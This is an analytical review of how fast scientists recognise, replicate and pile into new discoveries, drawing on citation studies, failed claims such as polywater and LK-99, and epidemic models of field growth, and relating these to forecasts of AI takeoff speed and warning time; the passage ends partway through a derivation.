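# How Quickly Research Communities Exploit a Breakthrough, and What That Implies for AI Takeoff

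## The question and the stages that follow a discovery

When a scientist publishes an important discovery, other researchers read it, check it, learn the method and try to improve on it. Depending on the field, this can take anything from months to decades. Suppose a small team finds a much better way to build artificial intelligence (AI). How long would other groups take to turn the idea into a powerful system, and would anyone notice early enough to respond? According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), one of the main disagreements among forecasters is whether further gains will be "observable in time to respond" once AI reaches human level on key cognitive tasks. Language models mostly drafted this review, under human direction, for the research organization RAND.

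The evidence on these speeds is scattered. Sociologists and physicists have studied how scientists crowd into new topics, other researchers have collected performance records going back centuries, and a separate group of forecasters models AI's future. No published study appears to extend an estimate from citation data to AI, so the links between these literatures are inferences.

### The main terms

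A breakthrough is a result that makes a new line of work or level of performance possible. Follow-on work is research that checks, extends or applies a breakthrough. The discovery of high-temperature superconductors involved both. Superconductors carry electric current without resistance, but only when very cold. In 1986 a compound of lanthanum, barium, copper and oxygen beat the old temperature record, and in 1987 a related compound containing yttrium beat it by much more. The yttrium compound was follow-on work to the lanthanum breakthrough, though it was arguably a breakthrough in its own right.

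That ambiguity is common. *Identifying potential breakthrough publications using refined citation analyses* (2015) describes an attempt to separate breakthroughs from follow-on work by computer. The researchers started with 263,148 very highly cited papers, looked for pairs in which one cited the other, and removed those that seemed to owe too much to an earlier candidate. This left 179,347 papers, so by that test about a third of the most cited papers were follow-on work, although the researchers admit that they set the threshold arbitrarily.

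A discontinuity is a jump above the earlier trend. The research group AI Impacts measures its size in years of progress at the old rate (*Discontinuous progress investigation*, 2015). Suppose a record stands at 600 units and has been rising by two units a year, and five years later someone reaches 800. The gain of 200 units equals 100 years of progress, and subtracting the five years that passed leaves a discontinuity of 95 years. The lanthanum compound was a discontinuity of 26 years, and the yttrium compound, which came from the follow-on work, was one of 140 years. The earlier trend was 0.41 kelvin a year, so 140 years of progress is roughly 57 kelvin.

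*The Molecular Biological Bandwagon in Cancer Research* (Fujimura, 1988) defines a scientific bandwagon as a situation in which many people and organizations commit their resources to one approach to a problem. The paper examines the rush into research on oncogenes, or cancer genes. The theory behind the rush was that these genes arise from normal genes in the cell. Biologists had joined the DNA of two species in 1973, and over the following years they built the tools to test theories of cancer at the molecular level.

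A paradigm is a basic approach to building AI, within which researchers make many smaller improvements. The current one is large language models, which learn from huge quantities of text. *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, counts deep learning (the training of many-layered neural networks) and language models as two past shifts, and uses Lindy's law to guess when the next will come. Under this law, the median time something will continue to last equals the time it has already lasted. Language models of this kind are nine years old, so the median wait for an equally big advance is nine more years, with a 25 percent chance of one within three. For a shift as big as deep learning, there is a 25 percent chance within five years. These figures fit the simplest version of the rule, in which the chance of waiting more than *t* further years after *n* years is *n*/(*n*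 + *t*); setting that to 75 percent gives *t* = *n*/3. The rule is suited to cases where only a thing's age is known, so these estimates deserve little weight.

AI takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Forecasters mark its beginning and end in different places, so their numbers can't be compared directly. Sarma and colleagues contrast two well-known definitions. The philosopher Nick Bostrom measures the time from human-level to superintelligent AI, and calls takeoff fast if it takes minutes to days, moderate if it takes months to years, and slow if it takes decades or more. The AI researcher Paul Christiano uses economic growth, and calls takeoff slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Tom Davidson's 2023 model for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy starts earlier, when AI could readily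 automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks by economic value, and ends at 100 percent. Its median is about three years, assuming AI improves within the present paradigm. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) estimates that, at full speed, it would take 18 months to go from an AI that automates machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every domain. Because these two models measure different intervals, the gap between three years and 18 months doesn't by itself show that they disagree about pace.

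Warning time is the interval between a public sign that a dangerous capability is coming and its arrival. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) illustrates it with a mathematical model in which AI speeds up its own improvement. If progress comes in a great many tiny steps, it doubles every 4.5 months at the start and becomes infinite after 16.65 months. If each new idea adds 1 percent, a statistical test for such an explosion gives a result after about 6.6 months on average, which leaves roughly ten months of warning. The date is much harder to predict when progress comes from a few large ideas, and the chance of an explosion within a year rises to between 14 and 20 percent. The paper presents these numbers as illustrations of its theorems, not as forecasts, but in the model warning time depends partly on how breakthroughs happen.

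### Five stages, and why they overlap

Five stages follow a breakthrough. Recognition comes when other scientists accept that the result matters. Replication comes when an independent group obtains the same result. Entry comes when researchers take up the new line of work, which may become a bandwagon. Improvement in performance shows up in records and test scores. Wide use begins when people outside research adopt the result, and it can start late and then spread very fast. ChatGPT appeared about five years after the transformer, the network design it runs on, but Sarma and colleagues note that it reached 100 million users within two months of launch.

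Real cases seldom follow this logical order. According to Fujimura, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) funded 54 oncogene projects with $5.5 million in 1983 and 648 with $103.2 million in 1987. Yet in 1984 the journal *Science* still described the evidence that oncogenes cause human cancers as "circumstantial". Many researchers were entering the field before anyone had settled whether its central claim was true, and Fujimura judges that by 1984 they were joining mainly because others had. Some of the growth may be relabelling, since the NIH created its oncogene category only in 1983. But its spending on genetic manipulation in cancer research, for which figures go back to 1977, also grew about twelvefold in ten years.

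Scientists have reasons not to wait for certainty. A tumor virologist told Fujimura that funders turn down work that promises no progress within five years, so a laboratory that waits may not get a grant. Replication also leads to attempts at improvement, because a group that has repeated an experiment has the equipment and knows the method, and the obvious next step is to vary the recipe.

The oncogene case also shows why a surge of papers is not the same as a surge in capability. Fujimura, writing after the twelvefold rise in projects, reports some success against a few leukemias but no cures or reliable treatments for solid tumors, which make up most human cancers. Biologists had surely learned a good deal, but they could not yet do much with it for patients, and a count of papers or grants would not have shown that. People who study science have long drawn this distinction. *Knowledge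 and structures of scientific growth measurement of a cancer problem domain*, which covers researchers who worked on the enzyme reverse transcriptase from 1970 to 1974, sets out to distinguish growth in knowledge from "a proliferating research literature".

The mismatch can also run the other way, with a modest improvement in performance drawing many researchers into an area. AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition program, drew much of the AI field into deep learning, yet AI Impacts estimates that its error rate was less than ten years ahead of the previous trend. That trend is based on only two years of earlier competition results.

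### What the four kinds of measure capture

Citation counts measure attention. Redner's *Citation Statistics From More Than a Century of Physical Review* reports that citations to a major discovery often spike when other physicists recognize it. The average citation to the two 1974 papers that announced the J/ψ particle, an extreme case, came less than three years after publication. But Redner could readily pick out only 11 discovery papers with a spike close to publication, and many others gathered their citations over a much longer period. A study limited to "hot papers" will find that recognition is fast, because such papers are defined by early citations. One definition, which appears in *Identifying single influential publications in a research field* (2018), requires clearly above-average citations in two of the first three years. The data company Clarivate uses papers from the past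 two years that rank in the top 0.1 percent of their field.

Timing also affects citations, independently of merit. *The first-mover advantage in scientific publication* (Newman, 2008) concludes that in some areas a scientist who wants citations does better to write the first paper than the best one. According to *Prediction of citation dynamics of individual papers* (Golosovsky, 2019), this happens because authors who write soon after a topic appears have very few papers on it to choose from, so they all cite the same ones.

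Publication counts measure activity. Golosovsky writes that activity on a new topic usually grows explosively and then saturates. *Do scientists trace hot topics?* (2013), which uses American Physical Society journals, confirms that hot fields attract more new papers, and adds that a field may heat up gradually or suddenly after a few pioneering papers. We cannot tell from the count whether new people have arrived, because ten newcomers with one paper each add as much to it as one veteran with ten.

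Author counts fill that gap if the analyst counts distinct people. The 2013 study found that papers with more authors tended to follow hot subjects more closely, so adding up the names on papers could make a growing field look more crowded than it is. Even a count of distinct people doesn't measure effort, since one author may have spent a week on the subject and another five years. Estimating effort requires data on person-years, the work that one researcher does in a year, which publication records do not contain.

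Performance records come closest to measuring capability. They track the best result that anyone has achieved and disclosed on some scale, and the size of an advance depends heavily on which scale is used. According to AI Impacts, nuclear weapons represented a discontinuity of about 7,000 years in energy released per unit of weight, but were not clearly an advance in energy per dollar. The shape of the earlier trend matters as much. The steamship *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of its time if ship sizes were expected to grow exponentially, but 11 or 13 years ahead if the earlier trend is fitted with a hyperbola, a curve that was already bending upward.

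None of the four measures captures replication directly. Dating a replication requires reading the papers to find the first independent group that obtained the result. Measuring wide use also requires separate data on users or sales.

### Two opposite implications of fast exploitation

If researchers exploit new ideas quickly, governments and safety researchers have less time to act between a discovery and the danger it creates. But a field that takes up valuable ideas within months also leaves few of them unused, so a team has little chance of picking up a neglected one and leaping far ahead of everybody else. AI Impacts, in *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (AGI is artificial general intelligence, AI with broadly human-level ability), reasons this way about hardware: if adding more were a cheap way to get much better AI, it would be surprising if developers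 had left it untried until the end. Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, argues along similar lines that somebody will build a slightly worse version of a powerful AI before anybody builds the powerful AI itself. In a simple queue model, if valuable ideas arrive at a rate of *a* per year and each waits *L* years on average before someone exploits it, the stock of unused ideas averages *a* × *L*. With made-up figures, four ideas a year and a five-year wait leave 20 ideas unused on average, while a six-month wait leaves two. Cutting *L* by a factor of ten therefore cuts both the time to react after a discovery and the stock of ideas from which a hidden jump could come by the same factor.

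The queue holds only ideas that somebody has already had. Intelligence may rest on one simple algorithm that nobody has found. If so, the field's fast work on past discoveries would not have exploited it, and fast follow-on work after its discovery would only shorten the warning. AI Impacts answers that people have invented many simple things, yet large discontinuities are rare, so anyone who believes in the single algorithm needs a strong reason to think intelligence is an unusually simple invention. That is a fair demand, but AI Impacts regards the question as open and wrote when the AI advance under discussion was AlphaZero, a game-playing program. Secrecy also limits the argument, because other groups cannot exploit an idea that one company keeps to itself.

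## How long recognition and replication take

In the queue model, an idea sits unused until somebody notices and exploits it. Part of this delay is the recognition lag, the time from a result's first appearance to its wide acceptance as important. Replication may come before that acceptance or long after it. Recognition and replication have each taken weeks in some cases and decades in others.

### How soon other researchers notice

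The 1974 J/ψ papers and the 1987 paper on the yttrium superconductor are at the fast end. The average citation to the J/ψ papers came less than three years after publication. Redner's *Citation Statistics From More Than a Century of Physical Review* gives the superconductor paper 625 citations with an average age of 1.94 years, against 6.2 years for all papers in the Physical Review journals. These averages are low because physicists noticed the discoveries at once and also soon stopped citing the original papers. A low average is therefore good evidence of quick recognition, but a high one is poor evidence of slow recognition. Steven Weinberg's 1967 paper "A Model of Leptons", a major advance in particle theory, has an average citation age of about 15 years because physicists went on citing it for decades.

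Ordinary papers take longer to draw any response. *Citation Analysis of Computer Systems Papers* (Frachtenberg, 2023) followed 2,088 papers from 50 computer systems conferences held in 2017. The first citation arrived after about nine months on average. Six months after publication, 1,191 of the papers still had no citations, but after five years only 32 had none. Researchers noticed the work sooner than the nine-month average suggests, since they had to write their own papers and get them through review before a citation could appear. However, many early citations came from the original authors, which shortens the average without showing that anyone else had noticed the work. Among papers cited within six months, self-citations averaged 56 percent.

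Most papers that end up very influential show signs of it early. *Qualifying threshold of "take-off" stage for successfully disseminated creative ideas* (Liang, Hou and colleagues, 2019) examined 7,927 papers from 2008 that ranked in the top 1 percent of their fields. Most had received a tenth of their citations within two years and a quarter within four. But the study covers only about ten years of citations, so it could not include papers that took 20 years to be recognized.

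### Sleeping beauties

Some papers do take that long to be recognized. Bibliometricians, who study publication statistics, call a paper a sleeping beauty if other researchers ignore it for years and then suddenly start citing it. Redner found eight sleeping beauties among well-cited *Physical Review* papers. Clarence Zener's 1951 paper on magnetism in manganese compounds was cited 37 times in its first four decades and more than 600 times afterwards, when physicists became excited about a related effect called colossal magnetoresistance. The 1935 paper by Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen, which questioned whether quantum mechanics is complete, was cited 82 times before 1990 and 515 times from 1990 through 2003.

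Redner's cut-offs for this category are arbitrary, as he says himself. Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015), in *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*, avoid cut-offs by giving every paper a score, the beauty coefficient *B*. Plot a paper's yearly citations against its age, and draw a straight line from the year of publication to the peak year. A sleeping beauty's curve sags far below that line. The coefficient adds up the sag, year by year:

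*B* = sum, from *t* = 0 to *t* = *m*, of (ℓₜ − cₜ) / max(1, cₜ)

Here cₜ is the number of citations in year *t*, *m* is the peak year, and ℓₜ = c₀ + (cₘ − c₀) × *t*/*m* is the height of the line. Dividing by cₜ lowers the score of a paper that was already getting citations during its supposed sleep. Take an invented paper whose citations peak at ten in its fifth year:

| Year after publication | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
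|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citations, cₜ | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 10 |
| Line, ℓₜ | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
| Gap, ℓₜ − cₜ | 0 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 6 | 0 |
| Gap ÷ max(1, cₜ) | 0 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 3 | 0 |

The last row adds up to *B* = 13. The paper "awakens" in year 4, when its curve is farthest from the line. If its citations had risen by two every year, it would have scored zero. A score of 13 is not exceptional, since the top 1 percent of the 22 million papers in the study starts at about 33. A paper with no citations before year 50 and 100 in that year would score 2,450.

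The highest score, 11,600, belongs to a 1906 paper by Herbert Freundlich on adsorption, which awoke in 2002. Karl Pearson's 1901 paper, an origin of the statistical method called principal component analysis, awoke in the same year. The coefficient measures how long a paper went without citations, but the idea in it may have been in use for much of that time. Statisticians were using principal component analysis long before 2002 without citing Pearson for it, and physicists had argued about the Einstein paper for decades before its citations rose sharply. The literature has also grown enormously since 1906, which by itself pushes citations towards recent years, and Ke and colleagues warn that scores for papers of different ages may not be comparable.

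Ke and colleagues conclude that such neglect is not exceptional, because scores run continuously from low to extreme with no natural boundary. But it looks very rare under strict definitions. *Dormitory of Physical and Engineering Sciences* (2015) found that of 989,205 physics papers that went five years without a citation, only 52 (about one in 19,000) averaged five or more a year over the next two years. *Sleeping Beauties in Medical Research* (van Raan and Winnink, 2019) used a looser test, which allowed up to one citation a year during the sleep and required at least five a year during the five years after it. About one in 800 little-cited medical papers met that test. In the latest data, the number of awakenings falls roughly as the cube of the sleeping time, so a sleep twice as long is about one-eighth as common.

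Most little-cited papers probably deserve their obscurity, so these ratios are a poor measure of how often a field overlooks good work. The share of important papers that slept first is a better measure, and the medical data allow a rough estimate of it. Van Raan and Winnink found 343 sleepers among the papers of 2000, and by 2018, 57 percent of them, or about 195, had reached the top tenth by citations. The top tenth of that year's 289,966 medical papers contains about 29,000, so roughly 0.7 percent of them had slept through their first five years. By this measure, long neglect of important medical work is unusual. The estimate leaves out papers that are still unrecognized, which can't be counted.

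Among the 1,000 papers with the highest beauty coefficients, which measure delayed recognition, Ke and colleagues found that about 80 percent drew at least three quarters of their citations from outside their own discipline. This weakens the argument that a fast-moving field leaves few valuable ideas unused, because a field could exploit its own ideas very quickly and still miss one in a neighbouring literature for 50 years.

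### Attention and acceptance in the ulcer case

The link between the bacterium *Helicobacter pylori* and peptic ulcers is a popular example of slow recognition. Doctors used to blame these ulcers mainly on stress and lifestyle. In the early 1980s Barry Marshall and Robin Warren examined 13 patients with duodenal ulcers and found the bacterium in all of them. *Towards an explanatory and computational theory of scientific discovery* (2009) notes that Marshall and Warren met resistance from ulcer researchers.

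Marshall and Warren's main paper appeared in *The Lancet* in 1984. *Predictive Effects of Novelty Measured by Temporal Embeddings* (He and Chen, 2018) reports that about 10 percent of the research articles on peptic ulcers published in 1986 cited the *Lancet* paper. The first burst of citations to the *Lancet* paper ran from 1986 to 1988, and growth in the number of ulcer publications peaked in 1988. The 2018 paper attributes part of that growth to the discovery, which is plausible, though the timing alone can't prove it. In 1994 a panel convened by the US National Institutes of Health recommended antibiotics for infected ulcer patients, and Marshall and Warren received the Nobel Prize in 2005.

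The recognition lag was two, four, ten or 21 years, depending on what counts as recognition. The researchers who resisted the claim were at least paying attention to it. The two-year figure matters most for forecasting, because by then a good part of the field knew what to test.

### Why good results go unnoticed

Sen Chai of ESSEC Business School and Anoop Menon of the Wharton School studied more than 5.3 million life-science papers from 1970 to 1999 to find general causes of neglect. They measured a paper's novelty by how unusual its combination of topics was, and the crowding of its area by how often other papers used the same keywords. In an interview with Knowledge at Wharton, Menon said that very novel papers were less likely to catch on, as earlier studies had found. Crowding had a separate effect. Where a topic had 10,000 more citations on average, a paper's chance of reaching the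 top 1 percent fell by more than 10 percent.

Menon's example is RNA interference, a process by which cells silence genes. Two teams discovered its trigger at about the same time, one in plants and one in the worm *C. elegans*. Many plant researchers were already publishing on similar questions, and the plant result was overlooked among their papers. The worm result later won a Nobel Prize. The comparison is useful because the idea was the same in both cases. The statistical result is harder to interpret, since crowded topics may attract more routine papers, and keyword counts can't fully correct for that. If the effect is real, new results on a bandwagon topic are harder to notice. Menon says the effect is much stronger in a paper's first few years and fades by about the fifteenth.

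*Attention decay in science* (Della Briotta Parolo, Pan and colleagues, 2015), which studied the most cited papers in medicine, molecular biology, chemistry and physics through 2010, found that citations have also been peaking sooner and then declining faster over the decades. In most fields, yearly citations peak two to seven years after publication. But when the researchers measured time in papers published instead of years, the rate of decline hardly changed. This suggests that attention to a typical paper fades after a certain number of newer papers have come out, so if a field doubles its output, attention will fade in about half the time. A paper may peak early because other researchers understood it quickly, or because something newer replaced it before they got around to it, so an earlier peak doesn't show that scientists now recognize importance sooner.

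### Four claims that failed

A false claim can attract attention as fast as a true one, and researchers need replication to tell them apart. Four famous failures show how much the time this takes can vary.

In 1962 the Soviet scientists N. N. Fedyakin and B. V. Deryagin described water that became strangely viscous after condensing in very thin tubes. Ackermann (2006), in *Indicators of Failed Information Epidemics in the Scientific Journal Literature*, counted the publications on this "polywater" by year. Few appeared until 1969, partly because the original papers were in Russian. Then an American group published an apparent replication in *Science*, which started a bandwagon, and the annual count rose from 20 in 1968 to 132 in 1970. The replication was wrong. In 1970 Denis Rousseau and Sergio Porto of Bell Labs reported that their own samples were heavily contaminated, and by 1973 the annual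 count had fallen to 13.

At a news conference on 23 March 1989, the electrochemists Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons announced evidence of cold nuclear fusion in palladium electrodes loaded with deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. Many groups tried to reproduce the result, and most failed. *Gatekeeping* (Messinger, Metzler and Price, 2026) says that the prevailing view became strongly negative within months. A Caltech team reported at a physics meeting on 1 May, less than six weeks after the announcement, that it had failed to find any fusion.

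The literature took far longer to shrink. Ackermann's figures show 246 publications on cold fusion in 1989 and 320 in 1990, after most physicists had made up their minds. Some of these will have been reports of failure, and others had probably been waiting for publication. But the annual count did not drop below a tenth of its peak until 1999, whereas polywater papers fell that far in three years.

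The claim about LK-99 went through the same stages in under a month. On 22 July 2023 South Korean researchers posted papers claiming that this compound of lead, copper, phosphorus and oxygen superconducted at room temperature and ordinary pressure. The ingredients were cheap and the recipe needed little more than a furnace. Within about ten days groups in China and India had reported samples that did not superconduct. By mid-August other laboratories had traced the most suggestive electrical signal to an impurity, copper sulfide, and found that purer crystals were insulators.

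The process took much longer in cardiac regeneration. From 2001 Piero Anversa and colleagues claimed that stem cells from bone marrow, or from the heart itself, could rebuild heart muscle after a heart attack. In 2004 two groups reported in *Nature* that bone-marrow cells did not turn into heart muscle in mice, but the field carried on. Kang, Danziger and colleagues (2025), in *Limited diffusion of scientific knowledge forecasts collapse*, recount that Anversa was forced out of Harvard in December 2015. In October 2018 Harvard Medical School and Brigham and Women's Hospital recommended retracting more than 30 papers because of falsified or fabricated data.

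| Claim | First attempts to repeat it | First prominent refutation | Collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polywater, 1962 | Few before 1969 | 1970, about a year after the American confirmation | Publications under a tenth of their peak by 1973 |
| Cold fusion, March 1989 | Within weeks | Under six weeks | Opinion within months; publications under a tenth of their peak in 1999 |
| LK-99, July 2023 | Within days | About ten days | Opinion in under four weeks |
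| Cardiac regeneration, 2001 | By 2004 | Three years | Retractions and a marked fall in citations around 2018 |

The difficulty of the experiment explains much of the spread. LK-99 was easy to reject because anyone with a furnace could make it and the test for superconductivity has a clear result. Other laboratories confirmed the 1986 superconductor within months for similar reasons. The heart experiments, by contrast, required operating on animals and judging where the cells in a slice of tissue had come from. AI developers can often test a published method on computers they already have.

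Power within the field also mattered. Kang and colleagues point out that members of Anversa's group sat on the editorial boards of leading heart journals and on grant review panels. Cold fusion raises the opposite worry, that a quick rejection may never be rechecked. Messinger and colleagues treat the case as an episode of gatekeeping in which the subject became disreputable as well as discredited. Few scientists will risk their reputations on another attempt at a disreputable subject, so the community has little chance of finding out if it was wrong.

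### Can the spread of a finding predict its collapse?

Many researchers cited Anversa's findings, but oddly, the citations kept coming from much the same circle of people and topics. Outsiders could have measured this at the time. Kang and colleagues tested whether such narrow spread predicts trouble in general.

The researchers began with 28,504 biomedical subfields, each built around a paper by an elite scientist, which together held nearly 1.9 million papers. A machine-learning model placed every paper in two abstract spaces. Papers lie close together in the "scientific" space if they cover similar medical subjects, and in the "social" space if their authors belong to the same networks of collaborators. For each subfield and year, the researchers measured the average distance between its papers and the papers that cited them. A short distance in the social space means that the work is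 circulating within its authors' own networks.

A subfield "collapsed" if its citations fell over two years by an amount in the most extreme 0.5 percent of all two-year changes, and then stayed low on average. By this definition, 4,480 subfields, or 15.7 percent, collapsed at some point. Twenty years after the founding paper, 90.9 percent of subfields in the widest tenth by social spread had avoided collapse, compared with 77.5 percent in the narrowest tenth. In a statistical model that controlled for size, age and citations, subfields one standard deviation below average social spread had 74 percent higher odds of collapse than those one standard deviation above. The model uses the previous year's spread, so it forecasts collapse, though only a year ahead.

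Narrowness is a weak predictor of a subfield's collapse. More than three quarters of the narrowest subfields had not collapsed after 20 years. If the three groups in the comparison had fixed members, about 14 percent of all subfields would have collapsed by that age, and knowing that a subfield is in the narrowest tenth would multiply its estimated odds of collapse by about 1.8. That is useful to know, but it is not enough to justify cancelling a research programme.

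Scientists may also leave a topic because they have solved it or found a better method, so a collapse in citations doesn't necessarily mean the work was refuted. In the researchers' model, a retraction in a subfield had no detectable association with collapse, which suggests that exposed falsehoods like Anversa's account for few of these cases. Papers in more than 80 percent of the collapsed subfields acknowledged new grants after the collapse, so anyone who judged a field's health by its funding would have noticed the decline late.

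### How little a surge proves

Kang and colleagues compare an early Anversa paper, which turned out to be false, with one that turned out to be right, a 2000 paper on cancer immunotherapy from the group of Tasuku Honjo, who later shared a Nobel Prize. The Anversa paper received 55.4 percent of its 887 citations (about 490) within five years, and the Honjo paper 11.6 percent of its 2,469 (about 290), so the false paper was well ahead at that point.

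Ackermann's analysis has the same problem. He collected six supposed signs of a failed "information epidemic" and found that four of them fitted both polywater and cold fusion: a few founding papers, a rapid influx and exit of researchers, the involvement of several disciplines, and an explosive rise and fall in publications. But he compared these cases only with ordinary science, not with successful fields that also grew explosively. High-temperature superconductivity, for example, also had founding papers and a rush of new researchers. The fall in publications does distinguish the failures, but by the time it comes, replications have usually settled whether the claim was right.

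Bayes' rule gives a sense of how much a surge should change anyone's mind. The numbers here are invented. Suppose that one dramatic claim in ten is true, that 80 percent of true claims set off a surge of papers, and that 50 percent of false ones do too. Then

P(true | surge) = (0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.5) = 0.08 / 0.53 ≈ 0.15

The surge has raised the probability that the claim is true from 10 percent to 15 percent. Suppose an independent laboratory reports success with 80 percent of true claims and, through error or contamination, 10 percent of false ones. One reported success then raises the probability to 59 percent, and a second raises it to 92 percent. If the first attempt fails instead, the probability drops to about 4 percent.

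The result depends mostly on how often false claims cause a surge. If only 5 percent of them did, a surge alone would raise the probability to 64 percent. Nobody seems to have measured that rate, but polywater, cold fusion, LK-99 and cardiac regeneration show that it isn't negligible. The second replication also raises the probability by less than calculated if the two laboratories share a mistake. Groups studying polywater used the same kind of narrow tubes and could all contaminate their samples in the same way.

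Warning of a breakthrough involves a trade-off between false alarms and delay. With these numbers, someone who raised the alarm at every surge would be wrong 85 percent of the time, and would still miss the fifth of true breakthroughs that cause no early surge. Waiting for one successful replication would reduce the share of alarms that are false to 41 percent, but it would miss 36 percent of true breakthroughs and delay the alarm until the replication was finished. For a claim as easy to test as LK-99, that takes a couple of weeks and is clearly worth the wait. If the test takes three years, as it did with the heart cells, a dangerous technology might arrive before the result. It would then make sense to respond to the surge by paying several unconnected laboratories to attempt the replication at once.

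## How researchers move into a new field

A successful replication gives other researchers reason to believe a result, but they don't have to work on it. A laboratory has people, equipment and grants committed to its present problems, and dropping those is expensive. Many scientists who accept a discovery never join the follow-on work. Other scientists, as in the oncogene case, join before anyone has settled whether the discovery is real.

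### Why they join

Fujimura explains the oncogene bandwagon largely by how easily newcomers could start. They could adopt what she calls a package, which combined the theory that normal genes can turn into cancer genes with standard techniques for cutting, copying and reading DNA. The theory explained which genes to study and why, and newcomers could use the techniques to study them. One researcher described the work in 1983 as a series of obvious steps: identify the protein that helps turn a cell cancerous, clone its gene, then sequence the gene. Fujimura calls such a project a "doable" problem because a laboratory can finish it with resources it has or can easily get, and the result will satisfy funders and colleagues.

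Sorting DNA fragments by length once required a centrifuge and what biologists called "golden hands". Standard electrophoresis equipment, which sorts the fragments with an electric field, made this routine, and experiments that relied on it multiplied. By 1982 Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory had published a manual for cloning genes. Walter Gilbert, who helped invent a method of sequencing DNA, tested how easy the method was by giving it to a student who had never sequenced anything. The student sequenced about 1,000 bases in seven months and finished the rest of the molecule in another six. Oncogene researchers also gave their tools away. One group received so many requests for its probes (DNA fragments that locate a particular gene) that a technician spent all day preparing and mailing them, until the group handed its stock to a non-profit supplier.

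People had different reasons for wanting the package. A 1974 review had harshly criticized the government programme that paid for most research on tumor viruses, so tumor virologists needed a line of work closer to human cancer. Molecular biologists had hardly studied cancer, and the package gave them a way to start. Students wanted a thesis they could finish and skills that would get them a job. One student switched from immunology to studying an oncogene after his professor told him, "There's the funding, go for it." An established scientist who studied radiation entered the field by sending one student to a nearby laboratory to learn the techniques.

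Another senior investigator, less happy with the trend, told Fujimura that young scientists need data quickly to win their first grants, so they avoid hard fundamental problems and take a small piece of whatever is popular. If he was right, researchers join a bandwagon quickly partly because it offers easy work, and counting them overstates how much they are attempting.

Fujimura's evidence comes from one American bandwagon that took off, and she leaves open whether packages matter as much elsewhere. A harder test would be to look for theories that came with equally convenient tools but attracted no researchers.

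### Feynman diagrams

Some methods are hard to learn from a manual. In 1948 Richard Feynman introduced line diagrams that help physicists keep track of the terms in calculations about interacting particles. Most early American users learned the diagrams from someone who already used them. Many learned at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, where Freeman Dyson taught the method to young visitors, who then took it to their next jobs.

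In *The power of a good idea* (2006), Bettencourt, Cintrón-Arias and colleagues fitted several epidemic models to the spread of Feynman diagrams among theoretical physicists in the USA, Japan and the USSR. Japanese physicists were well prepared, because Sin-Itiro Tomonaga's group had independently worked out a theory equivalent to Feynman's. Soviet physicists adopted the diagrams more slowly. The Cold War had cut off nearly all personal contact between them and the Americans, so they had few chances to learn from an experienced user. The three countries differed in many other ways, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of contact, but the Soviet delay is what one would expect if printed papers are a poor substitute for a teacher.

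### The contagion model

The Feynman study led the group to add a training stage to the usual epidemic equations. Bettencourt, Kaiser and colleagues (2008), in *Population modeling of the emergence and development of scientific fields*, then applied the model to six other fields. It sorts researchers into four groups:

- Susceptible researchers (*S*) could take up the idea but have not yet met it.
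- Exposed researchers (*E*) have met the idea and are learning it, but have not published with it.
- Adopters (*I*, for "infected") are publishing on the idea and can pass it on.
- Recovered researchers (*R*) have stopped publishing on it.

With *N* for the total, the groups change as follows:

d*S*/d*t* = Λ*N* − β*SI*/*N*

d*E*/d*t* = β*SI*/*N* − κ*E* − ρ*EI*/*N*

d*I*/d*t* = κ*E* + ρ*EI*/*N* − γ*I*

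d*R*/d*t* = γ*I*

The contact rate β measures how often an adopter meets other researchers and how effective those meetings are. Early on, nearly everyone an adopter meets is susceptible, so each adopter exposes about β people a year. Exposed researchers become adopters at the rate κ, so the average adoption latency, the time from first contact with an idea to a first publication using it, is 1/κ. Further meetings with adopters can speed up the learning, and ρ measures how much. Adopters stop at the rate γ, so they stay active for 1/γ years on average. Recruitment, Λ, adds new susceptible people, such as graduate students, to the population. In some fields a fixed number of recruits a year fitted the data better than a fixed percentage.

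The reproductive number, R₀ = β/γ, is the number of people one adopter passes the idea to while active, when nearly everyone is still susceptible. A field can grow by contagion only if R₀ is above 1.

Bettencourt and colleagues searched the literature for each field, counted its authors year by year, and fitted the model to those counts by computer. The table converts the rates κ and γ into years.

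| Field | Susceptible at start | Exposed at start | Contact rate β, per year | Latency 1/κ, years | Active time 1/γ, years | R₀ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmological inflation | 930 | 6 | 13.41 | 5.0 | 4.8 | 64 |
| Cosmic strings | 14 | 5 | 4.45 | 4.0 | 0.6 | 2.6 |
| Prions and scrapie | 14,262 | 1 | 0.69 | 4.5 | 2.7 | 1.9 |
| H5N1 influenza | 9,057 | 1 | 1.47 | 1.4 | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Carbon nanotubes | 30,464 | 501 | 0.99 | 2.0 | 10 | 9.7 |
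| Quantum computing | 11,627 | 0 | 3.78 | 2.4 | 0.8 | 3.2 |

Latency ranges from 1.4 to five years, roughly the time a graduate student or postdoctoral researcher takes to learn a specialty. Active time varies much more, from about six months to ten years. The contact rate is highest in the two purely theoretical fields, inflation and cosmic strings, and lowest in the mainly experimental ones, prions and nanotubes. Bettencourt and colleagues consider this natural, since mastering a pencil-and-paper technique is easier than building and running a laboratory.

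Research on carbon nanotubes, tiny cylinders of carbon atoms, is the only field that began with a large exposed group. When Sumio Iijima of NEC found a new way to make nanotubes in 1991, many scientists were already studying related forms of carbon called fullerenes. They had suitable equipment and knew most of the chemistry, so they were almost ready to contribute. With 501 of these people in the model at the start, the nanotube parameters would produce about 200 publishing researchers after one year. If the field had started with one adopter and nobody in training, the same parameters would take about 13 years to produce that many.

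### Faster learning and its limit

The paper doesn't report an early growth rate, but its equations imply one. At first nearly everyone is susceptible, so *S*/*N* is close to 1, and adopters are too few for the ρ terms to matter. This leaves

d*E*/d*t* = β*I* − κ*E* and d*I*/d*t* = κ*E* − γ*I*

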